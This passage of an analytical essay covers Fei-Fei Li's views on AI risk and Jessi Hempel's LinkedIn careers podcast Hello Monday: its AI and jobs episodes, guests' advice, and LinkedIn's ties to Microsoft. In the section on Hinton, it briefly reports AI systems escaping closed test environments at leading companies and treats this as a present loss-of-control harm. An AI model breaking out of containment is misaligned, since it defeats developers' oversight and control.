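Li is less worried than some of her peers about existential risk from AI (human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe). She told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that she respected the concern and thought people should discuss it. But she considered other dangers "more pressing and urgent", including misinformation, disruption of work, bias and invasions of privacy. She also worried that universities could not afford research on large models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. In June 2026 she told Nuwer (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li*, that computing power, data and talent were all rapidly concentrating in private companies.

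Li has since joined one of those companies. In November 2026 the chipmaker AMD completed its $8.2 billion purchase of her startup, World Labs, and she became AMD's chief scientist (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026). A chipmaker would gain from the public spending on computing that she recommends, but she was recommending it years before she took the job. World Labs (2026) has promised "widely accessible open models", which would address part of her concern if AMD delivers them.

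Li seems to have moved further on weapons. In 2018 she called weaponized AI contrary to her principles. According to Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li once said weaponizing AI went against her*, she now says that war has always used the latest tools. She could believe this about war without approving of it.

Li's best-known opponent on existential risk is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning. In 2025 Hinton proposed giving advanced AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care for people even after it surpassed them. Li called this "the wrong way to frame it" and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency (zhangxinyue, 2025). They appeared together in August 2026 at a conference in Las Vegas, where Li asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate. Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people at everything within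 "the next few to 20 years", and probably sooner, according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*. He said people needed to start worrying now. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped from closed test environments at leading companies.

Those escapes strengthen Hinton's argument. They were far from catastrophic, but they happened, so loss of control is now partly a present harm of the kind Li says should come first. They also make her description of AI as a tool somewhat less convincing, because a system that breaks out of a test is doing something its developers did not intend, and their good values may not prevent it. Li is right that bias and misinformation already hurt people, but researchers can work on those problems and on control at the same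 time.

Li blames journalists for part of the confusion. In 2024 she said she cringed at news about AI because it was either technically inaccurate or "going after eyeballs", and at the Las Vegas conference she said journalism was not helping. Neither remark was about Hempel, who had made a related complaint about the press in 2015 but attributed the problem to reporters having too little time to report. A long profile of a scientist is one of the few assignments that give them enough time.

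## LinkedIn and Hello Monday: AI as a question about work

Hempel left magazines for LinkedIn around the time her profile of Li came out in November 2018, to become a senior editor at large. Talking Biz News' *LinkedIn hires Dahl to cover small business* quotes her announcement, in which she promised to keep exploring "the way technology is upending our lives". The notice is undated, but she probably joined in 2018, or in 2019 at the latest. A neighboring item says LinkedIn started 15 years earlier, which points to 2018, and the podcast directory Play Podcasts lists her show *Hello Monday* as running since 2019.

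LinkedIn already had an editorial team of about 50 and was expanding it. Roush (2018) reported in *Banerjee joining LinkedIn to head finance coverage* that the company hired a deals editor from Bloomberg in March 2018, and that its editor-in-chief, Dan Roth, was adding editors and writers in France, Germany, Australia, Brazil and the UK.

"At large" usually means that an editor has no fixed beat. Most of Hempel's visible work at LinkedIn is the podcast and the live discussions around it. An advertisement for a different post, *News Editor, Technology*, suggests what LinkedIn wants from its journalists. The company asks for at least five years in a traditional newsroom. The editor analyzes the news, encourages "top voices in technology" to post on LinkedIn, and looks for ways to increase engagement. Wired left traffic to a separate team, whereas the editor in this post is responsible for both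 news and engagement.

Hempel was still hosting *Hello Monday* in late 2026, when the show released a new interview on November 23 and a rerun from 2019 a week later. Her other title, senior editor-at-large, is harder to confirm. The last dated source for it is the 2020 biography from Digital Content Next. An undated biography from Masters of Scale, a business podcast, also gives her that title, and must be later than October 2021 because it calls Facebook's parent company Meta.

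### A weekly show about careers

LinkedIn's *Hello Monday with Jessi Hempel* had reached 432 episodes by mid-November 2026. Most last about half an hour, and in most of them Hempel interviews one or two guests. She records some before a live audience and offers longer versions to LinkedIn Premium subscribers. On many Wednesdays she also hosts "Office Hours", a live discussion on her LinkedIn page.

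LinkedIn advertises the show as "a pal" who turns big ideas about work into advice listeners can use right away. This is a different kind of journalism from her magazine features. At Fortune she mostly wrote about people who ran companies, while her listeners now are mostly people who work for companies or want to.

The show has long covered jobs and technology. Oregon State Ecampus' *Get Career Advice* includes an apparently older description of the show, which lists "How do we make sure we still have jobs tomorrow" among its big questions and names Fei-Fei Li as a guest.

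AI is a regular topic on Hello Monday but seldom the main one. LinkedIn released 31 episodes, including reruns and bonus episodes, from February 2 to June 1, 2026, and from September 21 to November 30. The episode notes mention AI for ten of them. Only one, with the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, is mainly about AI, though another, with the futurist Amy Webb, comes close. In the rest, AI is usually one of several reasons why careers have become harder to plan. The notes list topics and guests' arguments, and seldom separate Hempel's views from those of her guests.

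### Collaborators, tools and "superagency"

In 2024 Hempel interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school whose book *Co-Intelligence* encourages people to treat AI less like a tool and more like a collaborator. According to LinkedIn, they discussed how to work with AI effectively without losing one's human identity. Li's insistence that AI is a tool conflicts with Mollick's view less than it seems to, because Li is saying who is responsible for what AI does, while Mollick is advising people on how to get good work out of it.

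LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was the guest on Hello Monday on February 10, 2025. He had just published *Superagency*, an optimistic book about AI written with Greg Beato. *Reid Hoffman on making AI work for you* (2025) lists practical topics: using AI to advance a career, look for a job, be more creative and make better decisions. According to the episode notes, people should approach AI "with curiosity rather than fear".

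In the book, Hoffman and Beato argue that AI can increase human agency, which TIME quotes them defining partly as "the capacity to make your own choices". Someone learning a language might work closely with an AI system, while someone who wants to save energy at home might let it respond to prices and weather by itself. Hoffman and Beato count both as gains in agency because the AI helps people get outcomes they want.

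In both examples, though, the person using the AI decides what it is for, while at work the employer often decides. When an AI program reads a job applicant's résumé before any person does, the recruiter may gain agency, but the applicant does not. The argument is therefore strongest for people who choose their own tools and much weaker for those subject to someone else's use of AI.

Two weeks before the episode, Fortune (2025) ran an Associated Press interview in which Hoffman said more about what AI might become. Asked whether people were creating something smarter than themselves, he said that some version of superintelligence already existed and that people would keep increasing it. He also said that humans are "generally bad at transitions". That gives listeners a reason for some of the fear his episode advised against, since they may lose their jobs during the transition and never see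 the benefits that follow.

### Who decides what happens to jobs

Chowdhury's episode, "The Myth of AI Taking Your Job—and What's Actually Happening Instead", came out on February 9, 2026. She had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, worked at Twitter and co-founded Humane Intelligence, which promotes independent audits of AI systems. According to LinkedIn's *Hello Monday with Jessi Hempel*, she argued that people in power are choosing how AI changes work, and that everyone else has some influence over those choices. She too thought fear was the wrong default reaction.

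The title overstates this argument. If a company decides to replace its clerks with software, the clerks still lose their jobs. Chowdhury's point is about responsibility, and it is useful because workers, customers and governments can put pressure on a manager who has made a decision. But an executive whose rivals have already cut costs with AI may not feel free to refuse. In that case, only an industry-wide rule, such as a law or a union agreement, would give anyone much of a choice.

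Chowdhury and Hempel also discussed how people can regain agency by understanding and engaging with AI. This is probably the weakest of the remedies, because a well-informed employee can ask better questions about a hiring program or a performance score but usually can't inspect the system that produced it. Independent auditors might be able to. Chowdhury also offered an outside perspective that Hempel's Watson feature had lacked.

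Webb, who appeared on March 16, runs a firm that advises leaders on technology trends. She argued that people should embrace "creative destruction", the process by which new products and companies displace old ones. She thought people have more control over the future than they might expect, and that organizations should prepare for change instead of reacting to it.

Creative destruction can make a whole economy richer while leaving particular people worse off. The new jobs may be in another city, require different training or go to someone younger. A company can prepare by moving money from a declining business to a growing one, but a 55-year-old employee cannot so easily transfer 30 years of experience to a new kind of work. Webb's advice is therefore more useful to the leaders she normally advises than to many of the people listening to a careers podcast.

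### Starting out and staying employable

Several guests in 2026 talked about people starting their careers. On February 23, Hempel interviewed Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, a psychologist at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, about his book *Don't Be Yourself*. They discussed entry-level jobs, automation and the changing career ladder. He suggested that curiosity may matter more than authenticity as a skill for 2026.

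Jodi Kantor, one of the journalists who broke the Harvey Weinstein story, was the guest on April 15. She had written a book for people starting work, and she and Hempel discussed AI interviews and increasingly impersonal hiring. Kantor thought that trying to game the job market or chase a "safe" profession rarely works, and that people should judge a career by how connected they feel to its daily tasks. This advice is sensible if nobody can predict which professions will survive AI, though it is harder to follow for a graduate with debts and only one job offer.

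Other guests recommended adaptability more directly. Liz Tran, a leadership coach who appeared on March 9, calls it AQ, or agility quotient, and argues that AI is reducing the advantage of traditional intelligence. She sorts people into astronauts, novelists, firefighters and neurosurgeons according to how they handle change. According to LinkedIn, her evidence comes from her work with executives, founders and other professionals. To show that agility predicts success, someone would have to measure people's agility before following their careers, since it is easy to call successful people agile afterwards.

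On October 19 Lynda Gratton of London Business School told Hempel that moving into a field close to one's own is almost always smarter than starting over. An accountant who learns to check AI-written accounts, for instance, can still use most of what they know. But the neighboring field may be exposed to the same technology.

Advice of this kind can also improve one applicant's chances without changing how many people find work, a limit that no single listener would notice. Suppose a firm used to hire ten graduates a year and, with AI, now needs four. The most adaptable applicants may get those four places, but their adaptability doesn't create more. Whether AI is reducing the number of entry-level jobs is a question for economists. Of the guests whose episodes mentioned AI in these months, only Gratton, whose earlier book made an economic case about longer lives, came to the show even partly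 as an economist.

### If jobs disappear

Hempel came closest to the larger question on September 30, when she held a special edition of Office Hours about how people might get what they need from work "if jobs disappear". The discussion drew on a short documentary by the *Hello Monday* team. The invitation did not name AI as the cause, though in 2026 it was the obvious one. Seven months earlier, *Hello Monday* had called AI taking your job a myth. The September event did not strictly contradict this, because Hempel only asked listeners to imagine the loss of jobs, but its premise was much closer to her expectation of "huge job cuts" in 2013.

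On November 9, in a conversation with her friend Molly Graham about changing careers, Hempel discussed her "thesis on separating work from a job", according to the notes, which do not explain it. She presumably means that people can do worthwhile work outside a paid position, for example by caring for relatives, making art or running a local group. Such work can provide purpose, company and a routine, but it does not replace a salary. If AI eliminated many jobs, people would need another source of income before this idea could help them.

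None of the notes for these AI episodes mentions human extinction, people losing control of AI, or alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These subjects may have come up in the conversations, particularly with Chowdhury, who discussed why people fear AI, or elsewhere in the podcast's more than 400 episodes. A careers podcast has good reason to concentrate on jobs. But two of its guests advised against fear in general terms, and whether that advice is sound depends on which danger a listener has in mind. People can slightly reduce their own risk of unemployment by learning a new skill, but they have no similar way to protect themselves from a loss of control of AI.

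### Working for a company that sells AI

Microsoft bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion in 2016, before Hempel arrived. LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, later also took charge of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and the AI assistant 365 Copilot, according to Semafor. The head of the company that publishes *Hello Monday* is thus responsible for one of the main AI products for office workers.

LinkedIn's executives have also spoken publicly about AI and careers. Fortune (2024) described the company's "metamorphosis into an AI company" and reported Roslansky's view that the future would be more about agility than stability. Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer, gave an interview that Masters of Scale published as *AI will break the career ladder; that's good news*. Several of Hempel's guests have similarly advised people to be curious, adapt and not be afraid.

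That resemblance is weak evidence of interference. Writers of career books were recommending flexibility long before Microsoft sold AI assistants, and listeners can change their own skills more easily than national policy. Publishers' schedules may affect the show more than Microsoft does. Seven of the nine new interviews between September 21 and November 23, 2026, were with people who had a book to promote.

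The Hoffman episode is harder to defend. Hempel interviewed a founder of her own employer about the benefits of a technology that its parent company sells. The published topics were all about how to use AI or why not to fear it. She may have challenged him in the conversation, but none of the topics suggested that.

In an interview published by Microsoft, Roslansky said the acquisition was meant to help LinkedIn grow by keeping it "completely independent". He was describing how the business operates, not whether its journalists can criticize Microsoft. He also said it before he took on the Office products, which brought the two companies' management closer together.

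Hempel does interview critics of the technology industry. On April 6 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt discussed how platforms capture and fragment people's attention, a criticism that could apply to LinkedIn. In November she interviewed Claire Stapleton, an organizer of the 2018 Google walkout, about how employees who raise a problem at work can be treated as the problem themselves. A week earlier Theo Baker, whose reporting led Stanford's president to resign, had argued that Silicon Valley needs independent journalism. LinkedIn, Hempel's employer, released these episodes, which suggests that it does not want only praise for technology companies.

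But Google competes with Microsoft, and Haidt's criticism covers a whole industry. The notes for the 31 episodes don't mention any discussion of Copilot or LinkedIn's own AI products. Kantor's episode dealt with AI in hiring, where LinkedIn has a commercial interest, but the notes don't name any company. An episode in which Hempel asked how Copilot is affecting office jobs and included someone who had lost one would be a better test of independence. Her Twitter feature at Fortune is only a partial precedent, because she didn't work for Twitter.

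Hempel discussed her move on the Recode Media podcast. The summary of Vox Media's *Why Jessi Hempel left a superstar writing career for LinkedIn* mentions her explanation and what she learned about technology "from both sides of the divide", but does not include her reasons. Her remarks in 2026 partly explain the move. In October she told the writer Lindsay Crouse that she had quit Wired too late and talked about what staying had taken from her. In November, with Graham, she recalled taking a photo of herself crying on a Monday while she was struggling at Wired.

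Hempel's unhappiness at Wired was a good reason to leave, and it makes her move look less like simply accepting a technology company's offer. It does not show how she would handle a story that Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner, disliked. Listeners can see that LinkedIn publishes *Hello Monday*, but the show's standard description does not mention Microsoft. Adding a sentence about Microsoft to the AI episodes would be an easy improvement.
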